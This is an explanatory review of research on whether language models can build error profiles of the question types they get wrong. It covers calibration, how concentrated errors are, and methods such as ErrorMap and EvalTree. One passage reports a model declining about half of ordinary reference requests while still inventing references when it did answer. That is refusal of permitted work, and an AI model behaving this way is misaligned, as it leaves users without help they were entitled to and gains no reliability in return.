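# Can an AI model identify the types of question it gets wrong? Error profiles built from a model's own past failures

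## What is an error profile, and how could a model make its own?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue text, and it answers questions by continuing them. It gets some kinds of question wrong far more often than others. An *error profile* is a list of question types with the model's error rate on each, for instance 4% on short sums, 15% on chart reading and 50% on exact citations. Some authors call it a weakness profile or a reliability map. With an accurate list, a user can identify a new question's type and know how far to trust the model's answer before asking. The reliable way to get the list is to test the model. Asking the model for it would be less work, and a small body of mostly recent research examines whether that works.

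### A warning about citations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the standing instructions that it places before each conversation in its apps. In several versions from 2024, collected in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company instructed Claude to warn users, whenever it cited a paper or book, that it had no search tool or database and "may hallucinate citations" (make them up). The warning came from the developer, though a user could easily have mistaken it for Claude's self-knowledge.

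The sentence may still have been true. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*). Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses, so "I am unreliable on exact citations" would have been a fair statement from any of them.

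A warning without a number would also have given the user little information, because the share of made-up references ran from 10.2% for one model to 98.4% for another. *GhostCite* (2026), a separate test of 13 models, found a similar range, from 14% to 95%. One model in the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8, went beyond a warning and declined 52.1% of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were still made up, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. A comparison between two different models proves little, but this one gives no sign that the answers left after the refusals were reliable.

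A statement that a model gets citations wrong is useful only if it gives an error rate that differs from the model's rate on other types of question. For example, if a model is wrong half the time on every type of question, singling out citations doesn't help it.

### Question types, error types and two sorts of profile

A *question type* is a group of questions that a person or program can recognise before anyone answers them, such as trigonometry problems, chart reading or requests for a reference. An *error type* is the way an answer went wrong, which nobody can know until the answer exists. Topaz and colleagues found several error types within the single question type they studied. Some responses named no real paper, while others named a real paper and its correct first author but invented the coauthors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research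 Agents* (2026) reports Ansari's hand count of 100 fabricated citations in papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, of which 66 were entirely invented and 27 had partly corrupted details. Counts like these show a person checking an answer where to look. An error profile lists question types instead, because error types can't be used to flag a question before the model answers it.

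The question types in an error profile can be too broad. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o made up 28 to 29% of its references on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, and 6% on major depression. A single row for "citations in mental health" would understate the error rate for the less familiar conditions and overstate it for major depression.

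A *measured profile* is a count of a model's errors by question type, obtained by grading its answers. A *self-reported profile* is the model's own account of which types of question it gets wrong. The measured profile is the standard for judging the self-reported one. Both can be used for *flagging*, which means marking an answer as doubtful because of the type of question, and for *handing off*, which means passing a flagged question to a person, a tool or a stronger model.

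### Where a model could get its profile from

A model can most easily draw an error profile from general beliefs about what language models find hard. Its training text includes papers, news stories and forum posts on the subject, and it can repeat their content in the first person. Developers add more of this information through instructions like the one about citations. In a later prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic described the model's knowledge about itself as limited to the prompt and to publicly available information.

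Such beliefs are often right, because much of what makes a question type hard is the same for all models. I call this common part the type's *shared difficulty*. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks. The link between confidence and performance collapsed once he removed the questions on which all the models agreed. General beliefs also go out of date. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* summarises early results from Walters and Wilder, who found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and its successor GPT-4 18%. A model that applied the GPT-3.5 figure to GPT-4 would have estimated a rate about three times too high.

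A graded record of the model's own answers seems a better source. It would list each question, the model's answer, and whether that answer was right. With enough entries for each type of question, a profile could be made by counting the errors in each type. But a model does not have this record by default. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and its context, which is the text it is currently given. Answering a question doesn't change the weights, and the context is lost when the conversation ends, so the next conversation starts without any record of the earlier one. Even within a conversation, the model usually isn't told whether its answer was correct.

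Some products now carry information from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 lists searching past chats and generating memory from them as features that users can switch on. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude where part of its instructions came from, Claude said that memory notes and past-chat tools arrive as extra blocks of text in its context. If that account is correct, the memory is a record that the surrounding software supplies, and it doesn't show which answers were wrong unless somebody has marked them.

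That leaves two ways to give a model its record. A researcher can put the graded answers into the prompt, or can train the model further with its past accuracy as the target, which changes the weights. The model doesn't recall its failures in either case the way a person recalls failing an exam. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, noted that the models in their set-up had no way to tell text they had written from text someone else had given them, so a record in the prompt is evidence about the model only because the prompt labels it as the model's own.

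The remaining source is the signals a model produces while answering. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so each answer has an *answer probability*, the probability the model assigns to producing that answer. Another signal is consistency, how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A third is *stated confidence*, the chance of being right that the model gives in words or numbers. Each signal concerns one answer, but averaging it over several questions of a type gives a row of a profile. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) averaged the answer probability over five questions of a type for models that answer questions about images, without telling the models whether any of their answers were correct.

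These signals are appealing because they need no grading, but they can miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, with high probability each time, looks reliable by all of these measures except perhaps its stated confidence.

In practice the sources mix. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examined models trained to predict their own accuracy. Their confidence followed true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed consistency more closely on more distant ones. Training on a record therefore produced two kinds of confidence, and a user who saw only the stated number would not know which kind it was.

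### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good in two ways, and a model can have either without the other. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers, and *discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of its answers are correct, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong ones. Model B gives its six right answers 90% confidence and its four wrong ones 80%. Anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out every error, but Model B is badly calibrated, because answers given 80% confidence should be right four times in five and these are never right.

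The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. Model A scores 0. Model B has a gap of 10 points on six answers and 80 points on four, so its error is 38 points. The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Model A gets 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and Model B gets 1.

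Both measures have known faults. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out that expected calibration error depends on how the answers are grouped. (Putting all ten of Model B's answers into one group lowers its error from 38 points to 26, though the model hasn't changed.) They also note that AUROC partly reflects how good the model is at the task itself. Results also depend on how the model is asked for its confidence. The survey cites work by Dai in which more than 75% of stated confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values, which creates many ties.

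The same measures apply to a profile if the accuracy it gives for a type is treated as the confidence for every question of that type. If five of the ten questions are sums, all answered correctly, and five are citations, of which one is correct, a profile that gives "100% on sums, 20% on citations" has perfect calibration and an AUROC of about 0.92. The AUROC falls short of 1 because any profile gives all questions of a type the same number, so it cannot separate the one correct citation from the four wrong ones. If the four errors were instead split evenly, two among the sums and two among the citations, an equally accurate profile would give 60% for both types, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5. How well any profile can separate right answers from wrong ones therefore depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across types, which is called *error concentration*.

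### Single answers and whole types

In 1979, the psychologist John Flavell gave an account of *metacognition*, which is roughly thinking about one's own thinking. It included both knowing one's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task and monitoring particular answers. Research on language models has mostly focused on monitoring answers.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues, then at Anthropic, set the pattern for later work by measuring two quantities, each concerning a single question. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already produced is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The P(IK) predictions carried over partly to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. The researchers also recognised that a model might be learning how hard questions are in general rather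 than anything about itself. When they compared two models with similar ability but different training data, each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

Others used "self-knowledge" to mean something less closely related to error profiles. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models expressed uncertainty on 1,032 questions that have no definite answer, such as whether humanity is alone in the universe. A model could do that perfectly and still be unable to identify trigonometry as a subject it is bad at.

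Predictions about a type of question can be made before or after the model answers. Kim and Moon obtained theirs beforehand. They named a type, defined it in a sentence, showed two example questions, and asked how many of 100 new questions like these the model would get right. A prediction can also be made afterwards, by averaging the answer probability over a few attempted questions. Predicting beforehand can save computation, because the model may not need to attempt the questions. But it can be hard to make a model predict before it attempts an answer. Moran found that when reasoning models, which write out working before they reply, were asked about their confidence in mathematics, they tried to solve the problem first.

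Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition in language models and mixed results on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. In the work they survey, models predict their own success better than chance, but their ability is limited. They also report the sceptical view that apparent metacognition is a by-product of imitating patterns in the training data. If so, what a model states about itself would come mainly from general belief.

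### Three tests for a self-reported profile

Kim and Moon's study separates three things that a profile can get right. In one of their examples, GLM-4.6V-Flash, a model that takes images as well as text, predicted that it would score 80% on questions about spatial relations and 82% on visual mathematics. It actually scored 88% and 52%.

The **overall level** is the average over all types. On these two, the model predicted 81% and reached 70%, so its prediction was 11 points too high. In this average, an underestimate of 8 points on one type partly cancels an overestimate of 30 on the other. A profile that passes this test shows how much to trust the model in general, and perhaps nothing more.

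Flagging and handing off depend on the **order of types**. For any two types, the profile should give the lower accuracy to the one on which the model does worse, which random guessing would get right half the time. GLM-4.6V-Flash rated itself very slightly higher on mathematics than on spatial relations, but it was 36 points worse at mathematics. The order can be correct even when the level is wrong, for example when every rate is 20 points too high.

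**Information about this model in particular** is the most demanding requirement. If mathematics is harder than spatial relations for nearly every model, a profile that ranks those two correctly might reflect only general beliefs about difficulty. It would still be useful to someone deciding which answers to check. To test whether the profile contains anything more, one can predict this model's accuracy on each type from the other models' average on that type and this model's overall level, then compare the prediction with its actual accuracy. A type on which the model does worse than predicted is a *model-specific weakness*. The self-reported profile passes if it tends to be lower on those types and other models' self-reported profiles are not lower on the same ones.

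The warning about citations is true, but it fails this standard because it applies to every model in the biomedical test. A narrower statement could pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers about equally often in that test, in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses. Among those papers, however, Sonnet 4.5 listed the authors correctly for only 28.7%, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. If Sonnet 4.5 had predicted, before seeing any results, that it would have particular trouble with author lists, the prediction could hardly have come from general beliefs about language models and citations.

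## How concentrated are a model's errors?

A well-known rule of thumb suggests that errors are usually concentrated in a few places, but it is easy to misapply to language models.

### The Pareto principle

The *Pareto principle* is the observation that a small share of causes often produces most of an effect, usually put as 20% of the causes and 80% of the effect. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the unequal distribution of income and wealth in the 1890s. Joseph Juran, an American engineer who helped found modern quality control, turned it into a general rule in the mid-20th century. He noticed that a few kinds of defect caused most of a factory's losses and called them the "vital few". He advised counting defects by kind, ranking the kinds, and starting at the top of the list. Juran later admitted he had credited Pareto with a broader claim than Pareto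 had made.

The 80/20 split, in which 20% of the questions account for 80% of the errors, is an observation to check in each case, and for some models it is impossible. If a model gets 40% of its questions wrong, the worst 20% of questions can hold at most half of its errors, even if it gets all of those questions wrong. The split is possible only if the model's overall error rate is 25% or less.

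Software engineers have checked the principle on their own errors. In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) counted the faults in the modules, or separate parts, of two releases of a commercial system. They found strong evidence that a small number of modules contained most of the faults. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* confirmed this on three telecommunications projects that differed from the original in size, duration and programming language. Modules resemble question types in that an engineer knows which module a line of code belongs to before anyone finds a fault in it.

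### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of six types and gets 150 wrong, an error rate of 15%.

| Type | Questions | Errors | Error rate | Share of questions | Share of errors | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 10% | 40% | 27% | 0.67 |
| B | 250 | 25 | 10% | 25% | 17% | 0.67 |
| C | 150 | 45 | 30% | 15% | 30% | 2.00 |
| D | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 7% | 0.67 |
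| E | 60 | 30 | 50% | 6% | 20% | 3.33 |
| F | 40 | 0 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0 |

Juran's method ranks the types by their number of errors, which puts C first and A second. But the model does better than average on A, which has many errors only because it has many questions. C and A together have 57% of the errors, but they also have 55% of the questions. Flagging both types would therefore cast doubt on more than half of the model's answers, and the error rate among those answers would be 15.5%, barely above the overall rate.

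Ranking by error rate puts E first and C second. These two types hold 75 of the 150 errors, exactly half, in 21% of the questions. The error rate among them is 36%, compared with 9% on everything else. (Whether a user should flag them depends on what checking costs, which a later section takes up.)

Juran's ranking still suits his own purpose, which was to remove as many of a factory's defects as possible. A developer with the same aim might work on A before E, but someone deciding which answers to doubt needs the ranking by rate.

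### Lift, the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

The simplest measure of concentration is the *top-share figure*, the share of errors that falls in the question types with the highest error rates. It is meaningful only alongside the share of questions in those types, as in "half the errors in 21% of the questions".

*Lift* is a type's share of the errors divided by its share of the questions. It also equals the type's error rate divided by the overall error rate, so E has a lift of 50/15, or 3.3. C and E together have a lift of 2.4, while C and A together have only 1.03. Lift is highest for a type on which the model gets every question wrong, where it equals 1 divided by the overall error rate, or 6.7 here.

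The *Lorenz curve*, which the economist Max Lorenz devised in 1905 to show inequality of wealth, covers all the types at once. It plots the running share of errors against the running share of questions, with the types ordered from the lowest error rate to the highest. In the example, the curve starts at zero and stays flat through type F, which has 4% of the questions and no errors. After A, B and D, which share the same error rate, it reaches 79% of the questions and 50% of the errors. Adding C brings these shares to 94% and 80%, and adding E brings both to 100%. If every type had the same error rate, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unevenly errors are spread across types, the further the curve falls below that line.

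The *Gini coefficient* measures how far the curve sags below the diagonal. It is the area between the two lines divided by the whole area under the diagonal. In the example, the area under the curve is 0.339 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini coefficient is (0.5 − 0.339)/0.5, or 0.32. If 20% of the questions accounted for 80% of the errors, and errors were spread evenly within each group, the coefficient would be 0.60.

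### Concentration by chance

A Gini coefficient depends on how finely the questions are divided into types. If each of the 1,000 questions counts as its own type, 850 types have an error rate of 0% and 150 have an error rate of 100%. The Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 85% of types and then rises in a straight line to 100%, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.85. Every model with a 15% error rate has the same coefficient under this division, whatever it is good or bad at.

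In general, this division gives a Gini coefficient of 1 minus the error rate, the highest value any division can give, so Gini coefficients are hard to compare between models with different error rates. A value of 0.32 is close to the maximum of 0.40 for a model that gets 60% of its questions wrong, but far below the maximum of 0.95 for a model that gets 5% wrong.

The second trap is harder to spot because the types look reasonable. Suppose there are 200 types with five questions each, and the model's true error rate is 15% on every type. Each type will have 0.75 errors on average, but by luck alone, about 89 types will have no errors, 78 will have one, 28 will have two, and five will have three or more. The worst fifth of the types will hold about 52% of the errors. The Gini coefficient will be about 0.55, well above the 0.32 of the six-type example, even though the model is equally likely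 to err on every type.

One remedy is to compare the result with shuffled errors. The analyst keeps the types and their sizes, assigns the same number of errors at random among all the questions, computes the Gini coefficient, and repeats this many times. For the six types, shuffling gives about 0.08 on average, so most of the 0.32 reflects real differences between types. For the 200 small types, shuffling gives about 0.55, the same as the actual result, so chance alone can account for it.

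Another remedy is to pick the worst types on one set of questions and count their errors on a fresh set. If the error rates in the example are close to the true ones, C and E will again account for about half of the errors. The worst fifth of the 200 types will account for about 20% of the new errors, because they make up 20% of the questions. A later section covers how many questions each type needs before its error rate means much.

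The software studies show that a ranking can fail this test even when the concentration is real. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports that, in the system Fenton and Ohlsson examined, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in use. Engineers who relied on a list of the worst modules from testing would have looked in the wrong places after release. One possible reason is that the testers had already found most of the faults in those modules. But this result may not be typical. In *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) studied five releases of a telecommunications system and concluded that both replications contradicted Fenton and Ohlsson's result, because the same modules tended to be faulty before and after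 release.

### What ErrorMap found in 83 models

Much of the published work on how models' failures cluster sorts them by what went wrong in the answer, so it measures how concentrated failures are across types of error rather than types of question. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) is a broad recent example. ErrorMap is a method for sorting failures, and ErrorAtlas is the list of categories it produced.

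ErrorMap uses a language model, called the judge, to read the failures one at a time. The judge receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and names the first major error in a short phrase. In one example from the paper, a model had to find all the positive whole numbers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2,001. It found that the numbers are 10, 10 and 1 in any order, but its final answer gave only one of the three orders. It also did not explain why there were no other solutions. The judge labelled the error "Incomplete solution set".

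In the second stage, a language model drafts a list of categories from the first batch of phrases, revises the list as more batches arrive, reviews the result, and assigns every phrase to one category.

To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took about a tenth of each model's failures on each of 35 datasets, which covered mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. This gave them 7,049 failures from 83 models and a final list of 17 categories. The largest category was leaving out something the question required (15.6% of the failures), followed by misunderstanding the task (11.5%) and faulty logical reasoning (9.1%).

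These shares are uneven, but far less concentrated than an 80/20 split. The three largest categories account for 36% of the failures and the five largest for 54%, compared with 18% and 29% if all 17 were equally common. Covering 80% of the failures takes the ten largest categories.

Concentration also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. On three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, faulty logic made up 35% of the errors and miscalculation another 22%. The top three categories made up 68%, almost twice the top three's share in the full collection. A company that uses a model for one narrow job could therefore find that the model's errors are much more concentrated than those in ErrorAtlas, and in different categories.

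The category assignments are somewhat uncertain. A second language model accepted the judge's analysis about 91% of the time. It also chose the assigned category over a random alternative about 92% of the time, though that is an easy test. The researchers then reworded the judge's instructions and compared 100 of the resulting labels with the originals by hand. A quarter were for a different error, so a difference of a point or two between categories means little.

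ErrorAtlas gives shares of errors without error rates, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants an error profile. Unit conversion mistakes account for 1.8% of the failures, which could mean that models convert units well or that few of the questions involved units. The list doesn't count how many chances the models had to make each mistake, so nobody can calculate a lift from it.

### Tracing the stronger claims

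Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from ErrorAtlas and similar collections. They accept that no finite list of fixes can cover every error a language model might make, but argue that within one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, failures fall into a small set of recurring kinds. If so, a few dozen targeted fixes could remove most of the failures in that use.

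The estimate of how many fixes a developer needs assumes that the *m* most common of *C* kinds of error account for a share of ln *m* / ln *C* of all errors. Cutting the error rate from *e* to *ε* therefore takes about *C* to the power (1 − *ε*/*e*) fixes. With the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas, halving the error rate takes 17 to the power 0.5, or 4.1, which rounds up to five fixes, and cutting it by 80% takes ten. The published shares fit this well, since the top five categories account for 54% of the failures and the top ten for 84%. However, the calculation assumes that each fix removes its whole category, and an 80% cut still requires fixing most of the 17 categories.

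Two error types made up 86.35% of failures across 14 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*). Wen and colleagues sorted the failures by the error message that Python produced. The most common message, AssertionError, made up 63.64%, and in most cases it appears when a program runs but fails a test of its output. The figure therefore mainly shows that most of the wrong programs ran and gave wrong results, but not why they did. The second message, NameError, made up 22.71% and is more informative, since it means that the program used a name it had never defined, often because the model had not loaded a standard library.

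The number of failures is misleading too. Wen and colleagues ran each model ten times on the same 164 tasks, so their 12,837 errors average 78 per task, and many must be repeats of the same mistake. The models are also old. They include GPT-3.5-turbo and several versions of CodeLlama, and the best solved 63% of the tasks.

Arbuzov and colleagues say the result also held for 23 models on two harder benchmarks. They credit this finding to Wen and colleagues too, but it more likely comes from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024), which introduced those benchmarks. That paper reports the same order, with AssertionError first for all models and NameError second. This supports the ranking of the messages, but AssertionError is no more informative on these benchmarks than on the easier ones.

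For mathematics, Arbuzov and colleagues rely on *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models. GPT-4o described the errors in each solution, and a clustering program grouped similar descriptions. *The Architecture of Errors* reports that this produced 15 to 20 categories and that the top four dominate for each model, but the 2025 paper has 39 categories. Misunderstanding what the problem asked for, one of the common categories, made up 11.9% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors and 4.8% of errors by o1-mini, a later and stronger model. An even share across 39 categories would be 2.6%, so errors do cluster in this category, though modestly.

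The number of categories also affects the claim that new kinds of error become rapidly harder to find. Arbuzov and colleagues divide the number of categories by the natural logarithm of the number of failures. They get values of up to 1.85, at which finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures. The same calculation with Sun and colleagues' 39 categories gives 3.1, at which five more kinds would take only about five times as many. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that each collection supplies only one data point. They call for a study that counts the kinds of error in larger and larger samples from one setting, which they say nobody had published for language models.

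Sun and colleagues also found that larger models spread their errors more evenly over the error categories. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of errors due to misunderstanding the problem fell from 13.6% in the smallest model to 8.6% in the largest. If this continues in newer models, their failures will have fewer obvious common causes. The failures could still be concentrated in a few types of question, because a model can make many different kinds of mistakes in geometry alone.

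### When errors differ in severity

All of these counts treat a wrong date and an invented court ruling as one error each. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the answers of 21 openly available models to 10,000 questions by severity, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for confident fabrication. It uses a formula from seismology, in which the number of events falls by a constant factor with each step up in magnitude. For errors, the formula is log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*, where *N* is the number of errors of severity *m* or more. A low *b* means that severe errors are common relative to milder ones.

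DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but *b* was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B. Over the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 13 for Ministral-14B. The error rates alone would make the two models look equally risky. The kind of error also varied with severity. Failures to retrieve a fact correctly made up 71% of the mild errors, while fabrication was the most common kind of severe error, at 39%.

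The details are less certain than the general point. Wang's main result is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of *b*, according to human ratings. But the human raters scored only 519 answers from 15 of the models, which form only 105 pairs. Ratings by language models covered all 21 models and gave 31 such pairs. The method also failed several checks that Wang had specified in advance. For example, small errors on easy questions poorly predicted the number of severe errors on hard ones, and merging the scale's nine levels into five almost completely changed the ranking of the models.

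Weighting errors by severity can change a profile's ranking of question types. Suppose that in the six-type example each error on type A does five times as much harm as an error on any other type. A's 40 errors then do 200 units of harm, or 0.5 per question. This equals the figure for type E, where the model is wrong half the time, and exceeds type C's 0.3. Type A therefore ties with E for the most expected harm per unchecked answer, although its error rate is below average.

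The subjects that produced the most severe errors differed widely between Wang's models. Agreement between the models' rankings of the eight subject areas was 0.11, where 0 is none and 1 is complete. Law had the lowest average proportion of severe errors, contrary to what Wang had expected. Either the subjects most prone to severe errors vary by model, or the measurements are too noisy to show a common pattern.

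### From error types to question types

Even when a model's errors nearly all have the same cause, it may not be possible to flag the questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose that all 150 errors in the example were miscalculations, but that the model made them on 15% of the questions of every type. A user would have no reason to doubt one type of question more than another. Conversely, the model might fail on type E for ten unrelated reasons, and E would still be worth flagging because half of the answers are wrong. Flagging requires a feature visible in the question, such as "requires multiplying two four-digit numbers".

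Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sorted by error type because someone repairing a model needs to know the cause of a failure, and the topic alone doesn't show it. A model may fail on a differential equation because it misread the question, made an arithmetic mistake or applied the wrong rule. Wen and colleagues used their error types to write simple rules that add missing library imports, cut off surplus code and correct the indentation. The rules raised accuracy by 7.5% on average across the 14 models. They work on a finished program, so nobody has to predict which tasks will go wrong.

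Researchers can count errors by cause within each subject. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did this for MMLU-Pro and found that factual errors made up an unexpectedly large share of the failures on health questions, larger than in history. That would help a user decide what to check in an answer about health, but because the figure is a share of errors, it doesn't show how often such answers are wrong.

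Studies that report error rates give direct evidence of differences between question types. In Kim and Moon's example, GLM-4.6V-Flash was wrong four times as often on visual mathematics as on spatial relations. In a test with equal numbers of both, mathematics would account for 80% of the errors and half of the questions, so its lift (its share of errors divided by its share of questions) would be only 1.6. This is less concentrated than the Pareto principle, under which 20% of the questions would produce 80% of the errors.

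## How is a record of errors turned into a list of weak question types?

Suppose someone has graded a model's answers to several thousand questions. To turn the grades into an error profile, they must divide the questions into types and decide which types count as weak. Deciding which types are weak is mostly a matter of statistics. Dividing the questions is harder, because any set of questions can be divided in many ways. Researchers usually give this job to a language model, often a different one from the model they are testing.

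### Using a benchmark's own categories

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, often group their questions into categories. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, labels each question with a subject such as anatomy or marketing. MathCAMPS groups its 4,900 school mathematics problems by 49 curriculum skills, such as solving linear equations in one variable.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used these labels to find out whether models have weak types worth warning people about. They called a category weak if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. In MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one weak category, which contained 11.2% of the model's errors, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together contained 37.6%. If the 49 categories are equally large, each holds about 2% of the problems, so GPT-4o's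 weak category has a lift of about 5.5 and GPT-3.5-turbo's five have a combined lift of 3.7. These figures leave out a category with 0% accuracy, which the researchers treated as an outlier, although a user would want it at the top of the list.

The same cut-off was less useful for mathematics in MMLU. All five mathematics subjects counted as weak for GPT-3.5-turbo, so a warning based on them would cover every mathematics question and couldn't help anyone decide which ones to check.

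Ready-made categories can also be too broad. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the problems that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. A single accuracy figure for MATH hides that gap, and a figure for all geometry problems might hide part of it too. If categories are too narrow, each has too few questions for a reliable error rate, and the list of weak types becomes too long to use.

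### EvalTree

EvalTree, the method that Zeng and colleagues developed, avoids fixing the level of detail in advance. It arranges the questions in a tree, with the whole benchmark at the top and more specific groups further down, so that a weak type can come from any level. Building the tree takes four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question together with its correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
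2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering program puts questions with similar numbers into the same group. It tries every number of groups from two to ten, keeps the division with the tightest and best separated groups, and then repeats the process inside each group.
4. Working from the bottom of the tree upwards, GPT-4o mini describes each group by summarising the descriptions of everything inside it.

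Nothing so far depends on the tested model's answers, so two models tested on the same questions would get the same tree. EvalTree uses the grades only when it calculates the model's accuracy in each group.

The user chooses an accuracy threshold, say 40%. Because a small group can look weak by luck, EvalTree then applies a *binomial test* to each group. The test gives the chance of seeing that few right answers or fewer if the model's true accuracy were exactly 40%. A group counts as weak if that chance is below 5%. A group of 20 questions counts as weak with three right answers (a chance of 1.6%) but not with four (5.1%). A group of 100 questions counts as weak with 31 right answers.

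EvalTree adds a weak group to the profile only if all of its immediate subgroups with at least 20 questions are also weak. Suppose a model is weak on algebra overall because it does badly on abstract algebra, although it handles the four basic operations well. Listing "algebra" would be misleading, so EvalTree moves down a level and checks abstract algebra separately. Once EvalTree adds a group, it skips all the subgroups inside it, so no question belongs to two entries.

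Running so many tests produces false alarms. If 100 groups all had a true accuracy of exactly 40%, up to about five would count as weak by luck. Zeng and colleagues allow for this through the choice of threshold rather than correcting for it. A lower threshold makes the list stricter, but the user still doesn't know how many entries are false alarms. Checking the weak groups on new questions is a better safeguard. When the researchers sorted new questions into EvalTree's tree, accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the threshold and generally fell further as they lowered the threshold.

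Flagging new questions is also difficult because GPT-4o mini sees the correct solution when it labels a question, while a user with a new question has no solution. The user may not realise that a problem about a triangle needs a trigonometric identity until somebody has solved it. Some of EvalTree's groups may therefore not be question types in the strict sense, since nobody can recognise them before the question is solved.

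In the MATH example, GPT-4o mini both answered the questions and labelled them. It wrote the labels without access to its own answers or grades, so the resulting profile is not self-reported.

### TextDiff and QualEval

A more direct approach is to show a language model the failures and ask what they have in common. Zhong and colleagues designed TextDiff in 2022 to describe how any two collections of text differ, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it to compare the questions a model had failed with those it had solved. They gave GPT-4o 50 of each, all with correct solutions, and asked for 20 skills in which the tested model might be weak. GPT-4o mini then decided which questions in the benchmark required each skill, and the researchers kept the skills on which the tested model had the lowest accuracy. GPT-4o never saw the wrong answers, so it could describe only the questions and not, like the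 judge in ErrorMap, what had gone wrong in each answer.

QualEval, which Murahari and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the grades only at the end. In Zeng and colleagues' version, GPT-4o mini reads the benchmark in batches of 20 questions, lists the skills each batch requires, and merges the lists until 20 skills remain. It then rates how relevant each skill is to each question, and an optimisation program assigns two skills to each question. The skills with the lowest accuracy become the profile. Because QualEval has no tree, it can't replace a broad skill with a narrower one when only part of the skill is weak.

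### Scoring a list of weaknesses

All of these methods produce lists that sound plausible, so researchers need to check them, for example with fresh questions. Zeng and colleagues set some questions aside, asked GPT-4o mini which of them required each skill on a list, and measured the tested model's accuracy on those questions. Lower accuracy is stronger evidence that the listed skills are real weaknesses. EvalTree did best on this measure on both MATH and WildChat10K, a collection of 10,000 requests people had made to chatbots.

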